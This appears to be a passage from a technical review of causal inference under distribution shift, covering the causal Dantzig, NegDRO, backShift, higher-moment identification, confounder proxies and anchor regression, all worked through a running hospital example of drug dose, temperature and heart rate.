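With p covariates, β* has p unknown coefficients, and each comparison of means gives one equation. The rank condition for means is therefore that the mean shifts span the covariate space. This takes at least p hospitals besides the reference one, or, as Shen and colleagues put it, more environments than covariates. A hospital doesn't help meet this condition if its mean shift is a linear combination of the others. For example, one that adds four units to every dose gives the equation 4β*₁ = 4, which we already had.

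The regression coefficient for temperature is 1.5 in both the reference hospital and the second one, so their data determine only the sum of the causal effect and the confounding, β*₂ + c₂ = 1.5.

### Comparing second moments

An environment can also change how much a covariate varies without changing its average. Suppose a third hospital doses patients like the reference hospital but has unreliable heating, which adds random noise with variance 3 to their temperatures. Average temperature and heart rate are the same as in the reference hospital, so comparing means gives 0 = 0.

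Rothenhäusler and colleagues compare averages of products instead. Multiplying the outcome equation by the covariates and averaging gives

E_e[XY] = E_e[XXᵀ]β* + E_e[Xξ]

Since X = A + η and the shift A is independent of ξ, the last term equals the confounding covariance c in every environment. For the covariates that a predictor uses, the penalty of Fan and colleagues pushes this term to zero, which is appropriate only without hidden confounding. Here it can have any value, provided that the value is the same everywhere, a property that Rothenhäusler and colleagues call inner-product invariance. Subtracting the reference environment removes c:

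E_e[XY] − E_0[XY] = (E_e[XXᵀ] − E_0[XXᵀ])β*

If the matrix in brackets is invertible, β* is the only solution to this equation. The causal Dantzig estimates β* by solving the equation with sample averages. Its formula is the same as that of OLS, except that differences between the averages of two environments replace the averages from one.

| Hospital | E[X1²] | E[X1Y] | E[X2²] | E[X2Y] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
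| Reference | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Second (adds 2 to every dose) | 5 | 5.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Third (adds variance 3 to temperatures) | 1 | 1.5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Between the reference hospital and the third, E[X2²] and E[X2Y] both rise by 3, so β*₂ = 3/3 = 1. In the reference hospital, β*₂ and the confounding covariance c₂ add up to 1.5, so c₂ must be 0.5. OLS gives temperature a coefficient of 1.5 in the reference hospital and 4.5/4 = 1.125 in the third. Both are wrong because of the confounding covariance, which is 0.5 in both hospitals and therefore cancels in the subtraction.

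The same subtraction can also remove bias from measurement error. If every hospital uses thermometers with random error of variance 1, OLS in the reference hospital gives temperature a coefficient of 1.5/2 = 0.75. The error adds 1 to E[X2²] in each hospital and nothing to E[X2Y], so the differences are still 3 and 3. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that this works whenever the error in the covariates has the same distribution in every environment.

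The method also works when some covariates are effects of the outcome, such as the monitor alarms of the previous section, and it doesn't need to search through subsets. Rothenhäusler and colleagues simulated three covariates. One causes the outcome with coefficient 1, and the other two are effects of it. A hidden variable affects the cause, the outcome and one of the effects. The environments differ only in the variance of the covariates' noise, which is 1 in one and 4 in the other. With 1,000 observations from each environment, the causal Dantzig estimated the cause's coefficient as 1.00 and the other two as −0.04 and 0.03. Instrumental variables would fail here because the covariates' averages don't differ between environments, and because two environments give only one comparison for three covariates.

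When averages do differ between environments, instrumental variables, which compare those averages, are more precise than the causal Dantzig in small samples. In a simulation with one covariate and a mean shift of two units, the causal Dantzig had a mean squared error of 0.46 with 20 observations per environment, against 0.07 for instrumental variables. With 100 observations, both had an error of 0.01. For the causal Dantzig to use mean shifts as well, an analyst should subtract the same constant from a variable in every environment, because centring each hospital on its own average would erase the shifts.

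The weak point is the assumption that shifts are additive. Suppose doctors in another hospital respond twice as strongly to severity, so that the dose equals twice the severity. E[X1²] rises from 1 to 4, but E[X1Y] rises from 1.5 to 5, because the covariance between the dose and the hidden part of the outcome has doubled from 0.5 to 1. The causal Dantzig would estimate the drug's effect as 3.5/3, or about 1.17. Patients are no sicker in this hospital and the drug works as before, but the confounding is no longer the same. (A change in the distribution of severity itself would also break the method.)

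### Why one variance shift can replace many mean shifts

In the linear model, the matrix in brackets is simply the second-moment matrix of the shift:

M_e = Cov(A_e) + μ_e μ_eᵀ

where μ_e is the mean of the shift. The product μ_e μ_eᵀ has rank 1 however many covariates the mean shift moves. The covariance matrix Cov(A_e) can have any rank up to p.

For example, a hospital that adds two units to both dose and temperature has an M_e with 4 in all four entries. Average heart rate rises by 4, so we learn that β*₁ + β*₂ = 2 but not the individual coefficients. A hospital that adds independent random variation to dose and temperature has an M_e with positive entries on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This matrix is invertible, so this hospital and the reference hospital together determine both coefficients. Two hospitals would also be enough with ten or a hundred covariates, if the variation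 were independent enough to make M_e invertible. If the hospital added the same random amount to both dose and temperature, M_e would again have rank 1.

With several environments, the rank condition for second moments is that the sum of the matrices M_e has rank p. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give a version of this condition in terms of interventions. If there is a reference environment and the shifts within each environment are not perfectly collinear, β* is identifiable if and only if every covariate is shifted in at least one environment. They call this requirement rather strong, and possibly unrealistic when there are many covariates.

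Sparsity can make up for some missing shifts. A regularised version of the causal Dantzig chooses the coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that satisfy the difference equation up to a tolerance. It can recover β* even if some covariates never shift, for example when these are uncorrelated with the rest and none is a cause. Its error then shrinks at the rate √(log p / n), where n is the size of the smaller environment, so it can handle more covariates than observations.

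Analysts can check the rank condition without outcome data, because M_e depends only on the covariates. In a finite sample, noise makes nearly every estimated matrix invertible, so the useful check is whether the matrix is close to singular. Even when the shift is strong, estimates from small samples can be too imprecise to use. In the two-covariate simulation with hidden confounders, the causal Dantzig's 95% intervals had about the right coverage at every sample size, but their average length fell from 66 with 50 observations to 0.18 with 1,000.

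### The models that remain

When the rank condition fails, the data still determine part of β*. Kostin and colleagues define the seen directions S as the subspace spanned by the training shifts, which is the range of the sum of the matrices M_e. They prove that the training distributions determine the component of β* in S exactly but do not constrain the component orthogonal to S.

The reason is short. Take any vector α orthogonal to S, and rewrite the outcome equation as

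Y = (β* + α)ᵀX + (ξ − αᵀX)

In the training environments, αᵀA is zero because no shift has a component along α. So αᵀX equals αᵀη, and the new noise term is ξ − αᵀη. Like ξ, this term has the same distribution in every training environment and is independent of the shift. The rewritten model therefore satisfies all the assumptions and generates the same training data, but its causal parameter is β* + α.

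The observationally equivalent models, meaning those that generate the same training distributions, are then all the models with

- causal parameter β* + α
- confounding covariance c − Σα
- outcome noise variance Var(ξ) − 2αᵀc + αᵀΣα

where α is any vector orthogonal to S, and Σ, the covariance of η, is the same in all of them. If only the dose has shifted, α has the form (0, a). The effect of temperature is then 1 + a, its confounding covariance is 0.5 − a, and Var(ξ) is 1 − a + a². Setting a to 0.5 gives the model with no confounding of temperature from the first section, and setting it to −1 gives the model in which temperature has no effect.

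The data do not limit a. A temperature effect of 100 would require enormous confounding that almost exactly offset it. Few doctors would believe that, but the training distributions would be the same. Looking beyond means and variances would not help, because the rewritten model matches the full distributions.

We can identify effects exactly along the seen directions without knowing any single coefficient. If the only shift adds two units to both dose and temperature, S is the diagonal line through (1, 1). The data show that the two effects sum to 2, but the effects could be 1 and 1, or 3 and −1. We can therefore predict how heart rates change when a hospital raises both covariates by the same amount, but not when it raises the dose alone.

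*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) defines a causal quantity as identified if it has the same value in every model, within an assumed class, that generates the observed distribution. Narrowing the class can therefore identify more quantities, but the results then depend on the restriction being correct. An analyst who assumed that temperature is unconfounded would conclude from the first two hospitals that its effect is exactly 1.5, and the data from those hospitals would not contradict this.

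### Equal risks instead of equal covariances

The causal predictor also has the same risk in every environment, because its error is always ξ. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective*, base a method on this property. They call it NegDRO, for negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation. Ordinary group distributionally robust optimisation minimises the risk in the worst training environment. NegDRO minimises

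max_e R_e(b) + γE · (max_e R_e(b) − average of R_e(b))

where E is the number of environments and γ is a weight that the analyst chooses (it has nothing to do with the shift strength γ of the first section). The second term is zero if all the risks are equal. As γ grows without limit, the method selects the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is the same in every environment. The name comes from an equivalent form of the objective, in which the worst environment has a large positive weight and each of the others has weight −γ.

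It follows from the risk formula of the first section that

R_e(b) − R_0(b) = (β* − b)ᵀM_e(β* − b)

If M_e is invertible, this difference is zero only when b = β*. Equal risks in the reference hospital and one other hospital then identify the causal parameter. Wang and colleagues also note that two environments can be enough, however many covariates there are.

Negative weights make the objective nonconvex, so gradient descent could stop at a point that isn't a global optimum. Wang and colleagues prove that every stationary point is a global optimum when their identification condition holds. NegDRO's running time grows polynomially with the number of covariates. This is compatible with the NP-hardness result of Gu and colleagues, because that result concerns arbitrary pairs of environments, while NegDRO relies on additive shifts. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, invariant causal prediction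 and the penalised regression of Fan and colleagues both took over half an hour with 25 covariates.

If the condition fails, NegDRO still returns an answer. With the reference hospital and the one that raises doses, equal risks require b₁ = 1 but allow any b₂. The method then picks b₂ = 1.5, which gives the lowest risk. The result is the predictor (1, 1.5) from the first section, whose second coefficient is not the effect of temperature.

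The causal Dantzig can succeed where NegDRO fails, although Wang and colleagues describe NegDRO's conditions as weaker. Suppose we have data from the second and third hospitals but not from the reference hospital. The difference between their second-moment matrices is diagonal, with entries 4 and −3. It is invertible, so the causal Dantzig recovers the causal coefficients (1, 1). But the two risks are equal whenever 4(1 − b₁)² = 3(1 − b₂)², which holds for infinitely many predictors. One such predictor, with coefficients of about (1.17, 1.20), has a risk of 0.82 in both hospitals, so its NegDRO objective is lower than that of the causal predictor, whose risk is 1. Equality of risks gives only one equation for each pair of environments, while inner-product invariance gives one per covariate.

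Later work still treats additivity as the main restriction on the causal Dantzig and NegDRO. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* notes that both can handle hidden confounding but depend on additive interventions and assume that the whole system is linear. In a nonlinear system, adding a constant to one variable generally would not add an independent amount to downstream variables, so the confounding would not cancel.

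### Recovering the effects among all the variables

The causal Dantzig and NegDRO estimate only the equation for the outcome, and assume that no environment shifts the outcome directly. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) instead models every variable as a weighted sum of the others plus noise, and environments may add random shifts to any of them, including the outcome. The analyst doesn't need to know which variables shifted or by how much. The model also allows feedback, so doses may affect heart rates while heart rates affect doses. But shifts to different variables in the same environment must be uncorrelated, which rules out a hospital that varies doses and temperatures together.

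Let V be the vector of all the variables and B the matrix of their direct effects on one another, so that (I − B)V equals the shifts plus the noise. The noise has the same covariance matrix in every environment, hidden confounding included. Taking the difference between two environments therefore removes it:

(I − B) · [difference in Cov(V)] · (I − B)ᵀ = [difference in Cov(shifts)]

The right-hand side is diagonal because the shifts are uncorrelated. backShift therefore looks for a single matrix I − B that makes the left-hand side diagonal in every environment, a procedure called joint diagonalisation.

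Two environments are not enough to recover the causal effects. Suppose the only variables are dose and heart rate, the dose affects heart rate with a coefficient of 1, and a second hospital adds independent variation with variance 1 to each. Compared with the first hospital, the variance of the dose rises by 1, the variance of heart rate by 2, and their covariance by 1. These changes would also fit a model in which only heart rate affects the dose, with a coefficient of 0.5. If a third hospital adds variance 3 to the dose and 1 to heart rate, the variances rise by 3 and 4 from the first hospital, and the covariance by 3. An effect of 1 from dose to heart rate still fits, but the reverse effect would now have to be 0.75, so we can reject the reverse model. If the third hospital had added variance 2 to both variables, a reverse effect of 0.5 would still have fitted.

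Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove the general version. Assuming the shift variances, measured relative to the other environments, are nonzero, B is identifiable if and only if the ratio of these variances for every pair of variables differs between at least two environments. This requires at least three environments, and three are enough with probability one if the shift variances are drawn independently from a continuous distribution. The method then recovers every direct effect and estimates where the shifts occurred and how their strength differed between environments.

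Zou and colleagues use the same combination of constant covariances and changing variances, but with measured auxiliary variables, such as genetic variants, instead of environments. The auxiliary variables may directly affect every variable in the system, including the outcome, so possibly none of them is a valid instrument. The first main assumption is that the product of two different variables' noise terms is uncorrelated with the auxiliary variables. This holds, for example, if the confounders are independent of the auxiliary variables and the rest of each noise term has mean zero whatever the values of the other quantities. The second is heteroscedasticity, which means that the noise variances change with the auxiliary variables. The patterns of change for the different variables must be linearly independent. If the first assumption holds, researchers can use data to test the second.

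For two variables whose causal order we know, we first remove the linear effect of the auxiliary variable from both. We then divide the auxiliary variable's covariance with the product of the residuals by its covariance with the squared residual of the cause. If the auxiliary variable is a hospital label, this ratio is the change in the two variables' covariance between hospitals divided by the change in the cause's variance. For temperature and heart rate in the reference and third hospitals, the ratio is 3/3 = 1, the same value that the causal Dantzig gives.

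When the order is unknown, Zou and colleagues first find the variables that affect no others, remove them, and repeat until the order is complete. They then estimate the effects, starting with the variables that have no causes in the system. Under their assumptions, this recovers the whole causal graph and the size of every effect in it, provided the graph has no feedback loops. The method needs at least as many auxiliary variables as system variables. If the auxiliary variables were hospital labels, a system of ten variables would require eleven hospitals, while backShift could work with three. The newer method, however, can use continuous auxiliary variables directly, without dividing the data into environments.

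## When the hidden confounder or the outcome also shifts

The methods of the previous section can fail when the hidden part of the outcome, ξ, shifts, either because a hospital admits sicker patients or because a stressful ward raises heart rates directly. In *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity*, Bühlmann and Ćevid (2020) allow for both by adding a term g(H, A) to the outcome equation, where H is the hidden confounder and A represents the environment.

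### An error that fits the data exactly

Suppose the second hospital still adds two units to every dose, but its ward also raises every heart rate by one unit. The mean of ξ is 1 higher than in the reference hospital. Average heart rate rises by 3 instead of 2, so the estimated effect of the drug is 3/2 = 1.5, although the true effect is still 1. The causal Dantzig gives the same wrong answer, because E[X1Y] rises by 6 and E[X1²] by 4, and 6/4 = 1.5.

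Sicker patients can produce the same numbers. If the second hospital keeps the reference dosing rule but its patients' severity is two units higher, doses rise by 2, because the dose equals the severity. Heart rates rise by 2 through the drug and by another 0.5 × 2 = 1 through severity's other effects on heart rate.

Data from the two hospitals cannot reveal the error. The comparison of means gives one equation in one unknown, 2b₁ = 3, which has an exact solution whatever the right-hand side is. The full distributions don't help either. OLS gives the same coefficients (1.5, 1.5), intercept and error variance in both hospitals, as it would if the drug's effect were 1.5 and its dose were unconfounded. Invariant causal prediction would therefore accept dose and temperature as an invariant set.

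Having one more environment than we need to solve for the coefficients can expose the problem. Suppose another hospital adds four units to every dose and changes nothing else. It gives the equation 4b₁ = 4, which was redundant in the previous section but now contradicts 2b₁ = 3. At least one hospital must violate the assumptions, though we cannot tell which from the data.

More generally, let μ_e be the mean shift of the covariates in environment e and ν_e the mean shift of ξ. The comparison of means then solves

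μ_eᵀb = μ_eᵀβ* + ν_e

If some vector r satisfies μ_eᵀr = ν_e in every environment, then b = β* + r solves all the equations exactly, and the fit gives no sign of the error. Such an r always exists when there are p covariates and p linearly independent shifts μ_e. An additional environment makes the error detectable unless μ_eᵀr = ν_e also holds there for the same r.

A shifting confounder can produce this automatically. If hospitals differ only in the severity of their patients, each extra unit of severity raises the dose by 1 and ξ by 0.5, so every hospital gives an estimate of 1.5, however many we add. Agreement between surplus environments is therefore evidence against unrelated disturbances, but not against a single confounder that shifts in all of them.

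### What higher moments can recover

Kivva, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Effect Identification in Heterogeneous Environments from Higher-Order Moments*, show that averages of cubes and higher powers can sometimes identify an effect even when the confounder changes. They study a treatment T, a hidden confounder U and an outcome Y in two environments:

U = ε_U

T = aU + ε_T

Y = βT + dU + ε_Y

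The noise terms are independent and have mean zero in both environments, so the method cannot use mean shifts. The effect β is the same in both environments, and exactly one of the model's other elements changes.

| What changes | Is β identifiable, if we know what changed? | Main extra condition |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment noise, ε_T | yes | none |
| Distribution of the confounder, ε_U | yes | ε_T is not Gaussian |
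| Confounder's effect on the outcome, d | yes | ε_T is not Gaussian |
| Confounder's effect on the treatment, a | yes, except for coincidental coefficients | ε_U is not Gaussian |
| Outcome noise, ε_Y | no | |

When only ε_T changes, we take the lowest power k for which E[Tᵏ] differs between the environments. The change in E[YTᵏ⁻¹] divided by the change in E[Tᵏ] is β, because the terms involving the confounder cancel. For k = 2, this is the causal Dantzig's ratio.

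When only the confounder's distribution changes, the same ratio gives β + d/a. In the running example this would be 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the same wrong answer as before. To remove the extra d/a, Kivva and colleagues compute

R = (β + d/a)T − Y = (d/a)ε_T − ε_Y

R and T have only ε_T in common. If ε_T is skewed, E[R²T]/E[RT²] equals d/a, because both averages contain the third moment of ε_T as a factor, which cancels. If ε_T is non-Gaussian but not skewed, this step requires higher powers of R and T. The step is impossible with Gaussian noise, because the variance already determines the higher moments. It also fails in the running example as stated, because doctors set the dose exactly equal to the severity, so there is no ε_T.

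The coefficient a changes in the example where doctors in one hospital respond twice as strongly to severity and the causal Dantzig gave 1.17. Y − βT does not depend on a, so its variance is the same in both hospitals. Requiring E[(Y − bT)²] to be equal across hospitals gives a quadratic equation in b, whose solutions are the true value, 1, and 4/3. If severity is skewed, we can rule out 4/3 because E[(Y − bT)³] then differs between the hospitals at b = 4/3 but not at b = 1. When d changes instead, from d₁ to d₂, dividing the change in E[Y²] by the change in E[TY] gives 2β + (d₁ + d₂)/a, and the two terms can be separated using higher moments.

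Identification fails if ε_U and ε_T both change. The proof rearranges the outcome equation:

Y = (β + d/a)T − (d/a)ε_T + ε_Y

In this version, ε_T is the hidden confounder, aε_U is the treatment noise, and the treatment effect is β + d/a. The rearranged model satisfies the same assumptions and produces the same values of T and Y. For example, if doses also vary randomly, the data fit a drug effect of 1 with severity as a confounder that raises heart rate. They fit an effect of 1.5 equally well, with the random dose variation as a confounder that lowers heart rate. No moment of the data can distinguish these models. The same rearrangement works in every environment, however many there are, so more hospitals of this kind would not help.

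The same rearrangement turns a change in ε_T into a change in the confounder. So if we know only that one of these two noise distributions changed, two candidates for β remain.

To find out what changed, Kivva and colleagues first compare distributions. If T has the same distribution in both environments and Y does not, then d changed. Otherwise, they compute two ratios:

- the change in E[TY] divided by the change in E[T²]
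- the change in E[Y²] divided by the change in E[TY]

The ratios are equal if one of the noise distributions changed and differ if a changed. For the doctors who respond twice as strongly, the ratios are 3.5/3 ≈ 1.17 and 4/3.5 ≈ 1.14, so the test correctly identifies a as what changed, but it would take a large sample to tell these numbers apart. The test also requires that only one thing changed. If the variances of both ε_T and ε_Y changed at a hospital, the ratios would differ too, and the test would wrongly identify a.

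In simulations with exponential noise, Kivva and colleagues' estimates approached the true effect as the sample grew, while OLS stayed biased at every sample size. But their estimates varied more than the OLS estimates in small samples. With logistic noise, one of their algorithms selected the wrong power until the sample was large enough.

### Why a confounder shift can favour ordinary regression

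A confounder shift that prevents us from recovering β* can leave OLS predictions as accurate as before. If a hospital's patients are two units sicker, we can still infer their severity from the dose, so OLS fitted at the reference hospital predicts equally well here. The causal predictor's error now has mean 1 as well as variance 1, so its risk doubles.

| New hospital | OLS risk | Causal predictor's risk |
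|---|---|---|
| Adds two units to every dose | 1.5 | 1 |
| Admits patients two units sicker | 0.5 | 2 |

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) argues that hidden confounder shifts explain why ERM often predicts as well in new environments as methods designed for distribution shifts, and why models that use all the covariates often do better than models restricted to causes. Nastl and Hardt found the second pattern on 16 tabular tasks.

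Their argument uses mutual information. I(A; B) measures how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B, and I(A; B | C) is the same quantity when C is already known. Let E be the environment, φ the features that a model computes from the covariates, and Ŷ its prediction. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)]

The first term, conditional informativeness, is the information that the features carry about the outcome within environments. The second term, the residual, is the part of the features' information that the prediction loses. The first bracket is label shift (how much the outcome's distribution differs between environments) minus concept shift (how much its distribution given the features differs). The second bracket is feature shift minus what Reddy and colleagues call variation (how much the features' distribution given the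 outcome differs). The formula is an identity that comes from expanding I(φ; Y) in two ways and averaging the results.

Reddy and colleagues then claim that both brackets cancel if a shifting confounder affects both the covariates and the outcome, and one of the two causes the other. This leaves conditional informativeness minus the residual. They conclude that a model should learn environment-specific relationships instead of relying only on invariant ones.

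The proof does not establish the cancellation. When the covariates cause the outcome, it uses two inequalities:

I(φ; E | Y) ≥ I(φ; E) and I(Y; E) ≥ I(Y; E | φ)

But the rules of mutual information also imply that

I(φ; E | Y) − I(φ; E) = I(Y; E | φ) − I(Y; E)

The first inequality requires this common difference to be at least zero, and the second requires it to be at most zero, so both hold only if it is zero. Hidden confounding does not guarantee this. *When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues for the ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference, restates the result with the same inequalities.

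The running example is a counterexample. If hospitals differ only in severity, the distribution of heart rate given dose and temperature is the same in all of them, so concept shift is zero. Label shift is positive because sicker patients have faster heart rates. The brackets therefore do not cancel. OLS, with coefficients (1.5, 1.5), is the best predictor in every hospital. So a confounder shift can explain why ERM does well, but here ERM does well because it learns a stable relationship that isn't causal.

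### When environment-specific relationships transfer

In other cases, the relationship differs between environments, and a single regression on the covariates gives badly wrong results. Reddy and colleagues demonstrate this by simulating Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are pooled. In the linear equations they give, U has a different mean in each environment (−2 or 2 in training, 0 or 4 in testing), X equals 0.3U plus noise, and Y equals X − 2U plus noise.

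Within each environment, Y increases with X. But from one training environment to the other, the average of X rises by 1.2 while the average of Y falls by 6.8, so a regression on the pooled data gives a negative slope. IRM, risk extrapolation and group distributionally robust optimisation made similar errors. When Reddy and colleagues added summary statistics of X in each environment, such as its mean, the regression recovered the correct direction. Adding a covariate informative about U improved the predictions further.

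The summary statistics work because the average of X is 0.3 times the average of U, so we can use it to infer how far the confounder has shifted. Since everything is linear, the pattern learned from two environments also holds when U has a mean of 4, which is outside the training range. But suppose a new environment raises X by 1.2 directly and leaves the mean of U at 0. The average of Y would be 1.2, but a regression that has learned the pattern would predict −6.8, because in that pattern an average X of 1.2 corresponds to an average U of 4.

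The two new hospitals in the table above pose the same problem. Dose and temperature have the same joint distribution in both, but average heart rate is 2 above the reference level in one and 3 above in the other, so no statistic of the covariates can show which relationship applies. An environment-specific relationship therefore transfers only if something observable in the new environment indicates that it holds there.

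The information decomposition doesn't address this problem, because it describes a given mixture of environments and doesn't restrict how a new one may differ. Also, Ŷ depends only on the covariates, so a model can use different relationships in different environments only to the extent that the covariates reveal the environment. Reddy and colleagues note that mutual information does not measure accuracy, since a binary classifier that is always wrong can still have the maximum value of one bit.

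### Evidence from real data

Reddy and colleagues estimated label, covariate, conditional covariate and concept shift in eight tabular datasets, including ones on hospital readmission, income and food stamps. All the estimates were above zero, which they take as a sign of hidden confounder shifts. But the estimates can also be above zero when the environment directly affects the outcome. This is the case in the food stamps data, because states have different eligibility rules. Reddy and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4o to suggest possible confounders. It gave plausible ones, such as local economic conditions, but its suggestions are not evidence that those confounders shifted.

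The estimates of concept shift are also not credible. The outcomes are binary, so concept shift cannot exceed one bit, but seven of the eight estimates lie between 1.88 and 2.13. The two differences above should also be equal, but for hospital readmission, concept shift minus label shift is 1.96, while conditional covariate shift minus covariate shift is 0.01. The estimates barely varied between random subsets of the data, which rules out random error but not bias.

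The accuracy results are easier to interpret. Reddy and colleagues used three nested groups of covariates from Nastl and Hardt: those that are clearly causes, a larger group that adds those that are arguably causes, and all covariates. The table gives average percent accuracy in new environments.

| Method | Clear causes | Clear and arguable causes | All covariates |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted decision trees) | 69.9 | 76.7 | 77.0 |
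| Neural network trained by ERM | 69.7 | 73.8 | 73.3 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 69.6 | 73.5 | 72.3 |
| IRM | 61.2 | 63.0 | 64.9 |
| Risk extrapolation | 56.6 | 63.5 | 63.1 |

The two ERM methods at the top do best on all covariates, as the argument predicts. With tuned settings, the neural network reached 80.9% on five datasets, compared with 79.6% for group distributionally robust optimisation and 65.5% for IRM.

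The evidence for using non-causal covariates is weaker. Adding the arguable causes raised accuracy by about 2 to 7 points. Adding the remaining covariates changed it by −1.2 to +1.9 points, and lowered it for three of the five methods. A simpler explanation for most of the gain is that the smallest group left out some real causes.

Reddy and colleagues also find that conditional informativeness minus the residual is higher for more accurate methods. We would expect this with or without hidden confounding, because features that predict the outcome well within environments generally give accurate predictions.

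### Measuring a proxy for the confounder

With a measured proxy for the confounder, we can tell a change in doses from a change in patients. Suppose a blood test W equals severity plus independent noise with mean zero. Its average is unchanged in the hospital that raises doses, but rises by 2 in the hospital with sicker patients. If s is severity's effect on heart rate through routes other than the drug, comparing each hospital with the reference gives

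2β*₁ = 2

2β*₁ + 2s = 3

The solution is β*₁ = 1 and s = 0.5. The noise in the test averages out. With these values, average dose, temperature and test result predict average heart rate in a new hospital, whether the hospital changed its doses, its patients or both. But the test must measure severity the same way everywhere, because a laboratory that calibrates it differently would introduce a new error of the kind we were trying to remove.

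For individual patients, noise in the proxy does matter. In the first section, OLS gave dose a coefficient of 1.25 in a hospital that added random variation with variance 1 to its doses. Controlling for an exact measure of severity reduces this coefficient to its true value of 1, but controlling for a test whose noise has variance 1 reduces it only to about 1.17. Using several noisy proxies can make up for this noise. In simulations by Reddy and colleagues, prediction error in new environments fell when they used more noisy proxies for one confounder, up to 20, and when they made a single proxy more precise.

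Reddy and colleagues present a general result that adding informative covariates reduces concept shift, but their proof relies on a statement about what conditioning "usually" does to mutual information. A proxy can also make predictions worse, as in the first section's example from Zuo and Wang, where the proxy became too noisy. But if the unobserved cause in that example shifts by m units, using the proxy lowers the risk from 2 + m² to 1.5 + 0.25m². At m = 2, the risk falls from 6 to 2.5. When the training environments contain such shifts, an invariance-based method finds no invariant set. Zuo and Wang show that predicting the pooled average of the outcome instead is worse in every environment than using the observed cause alone.

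Proxy methods therefore need assumptions about the new environment. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) uses an assumption from Tsai and colleagues called latent shift. Under this assumption, the new environment differs from the training environments only because the confounder's distribution has changed. This covers a hospital with sicker patients, but not one that also changes its dosing rule.

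Even under this assumption, a proxy may not be informative enough to determine the best predictor. Suppose two illnesses produce the same distribution of test results, but only one raises heart rate. We then cannot tell from a new hospital's test results how many patients have each illness. Proxies can also be expensive, for example when they require an expert's judgement, so the paper's method selects the cases for which a proxy would be most informative.

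Another common condition is overlap, meaning the new environment contains only confounder values that occurred in training. Reddy and colleagues note that a 2025 method by Prashant and colleagues requires overlap and discrete proxies. Simulations by Reddy and colleagues suggest that proxies can help without much overlap, even when the relationships are nonlinear. But without further assumptions, training data cannot determine a nonlinear effect at levels of severity that the data don't include.

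If one confounder affects most of the covariates, their first few principal components (the weighted sums that capture the most variation) can serve as a proxy for it. Bühlmann and Ćevid describe how to remove these components from the covariates and the outcome before fitting a regression. In a simple case where the confounder affects all p covariates about equally and accounts for most of their variation, the overall size of the OLS bias also shrinks in proportion to 1/√p. Neither result helps in the running example, because severity affects only the dose and inflammation affects only the temperature.

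## Robust prediction in directions seen during training

When only doses have differed between the training hospitals, the data determine the best predictor for new hospitals that change only their doses, even though they do not determine the effect of temperature. This is because a new shift A within the seen directions S satisfies αᵀA = 0 for every α orthogonal to S, just as the training shifts did. The equivalent models, with causal parameters β* + α, therefore still agree, and each predictor has the same risk under all of them.

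### The robust predictor

Suppose a matrix M bounds the second moments of future shifts, so that M − E[AAᵀ] is positive semidefinite. Along any direction, the shift's second moment is then at most that of M. The risk formula of the first section never decreases when the second moment of the shift grows, so the largest risk over these shifts is

(β* − b)ᵀ(Σ + M)(β* − b) + 2(β* − b)ᵀc + Var(ξ)

where Σ = Cov(η). Setting the gradient with respect to b to zero gives (Σ + M)(b − β*) = c, so the robust predictor and its worst risk are

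b = β* + (Σ + M)⁻¹c

Var(ξ) − cᵀ(Σ + M)⁻¹c

With M = 0, this is OLS in the reference environment. As M grows in every direction, b approaches β*. For M between these extremes, the predictor relies less on confounding in directions where M allows large shifts.

The formula contains β* and c, and the training data may determine neither. But if M lies within the seen directions, then Mα = 0 and Σα = (Σ + M)α. Putting an equivalent model's parameters, β* + α and c − Σα, into the formula gives

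β* + α + (Σ + M)⁻¹(c − Σα) = β* + α + (Σ + M)⁻¹c − α

and α cancels. To compute the predictor from data, we can use E₀[XY] = Σβ* + c and write it as (Σ + M)⁻¹(E₀[XY] + Mβ*). The product Mβ* depends only on the part of β* in S, which is identifiable.

In the running example, let M allow dose shifts with second moment γ and no temperature shifts. The robust predictor is then

(1 + 0.5/(1 + γ), 1.5)

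The second coefficient is temperature's effect plus its confounding covariance, and this sum is 1.5 in every model that fits the training data. The worst risk is 0.5 + 0.25γ/(1 + γ), which never exceeds 0.75. At γ = 4, the predictor is (1.1, 1.5) and its worst risk is 0.70, compared with 1.5 for OLS fitted to the reference hospital's data and 1 for the causal predictor.

### Anchor regression

Anchor regression, which Rothenhäusler and colleagues released as a preprint in 2018 and published in 2021, estimates such a predictor without first estimating β* or c. An anchor is a recorded variable that nothing else in the system affects, such as the hospital or the year. If the anchor is a hospital label, and all variables are measured from their overall averages, the method minimises

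average over hospitals of Var_e(Y − bᵀX) + γ · average over hospitals of (E_e[Y − bᵀX])²

The first term measures how much the errors vary within hospitals. The second penalises predictors whose average error differs between hospitals. For a continuous anchor, the second term uses the part of the error that a linear function of the anchor can predict.

With γ = 1, the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the result is OLS on the pooled data. With γ = 0, the result is a regression on deviations from each hospital's averages, so differences between hospitals have no effect. As γ goes to infinity, the method picks the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose average error is zero in every hospital, if any exist. When the anchors are valid instruments and shift the covariates in enough directions, that predictor is β*.

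Under a linear structural model, the prediction error for any fixed b is a noise term plus wᵀv, where v lists the shifts to all the variables and w depends on b and the structural equations. If K is the average of vvᵀ over the training data, the penalty is γwᵀKw. This is also the largest value of (wᵀv)² over all shifts for which γK − vvᵀ is positive semidefinite. The objective therefore equals the largest risk over that set of shifts for every b, so minimising it gives the predictor with the lowest robust risk. The same holds for random shifts if E[vvᵀ] replaces vvᵀ.

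If the training shifts all lie along one line, the set contains shifts along that line of up to √γ times the root-mean-square size of the training shifts. If the training shifts span several directions, the set is an ellipsoid that is longest in the direction where the training environments differed most and has no width in directions where they did not differ.

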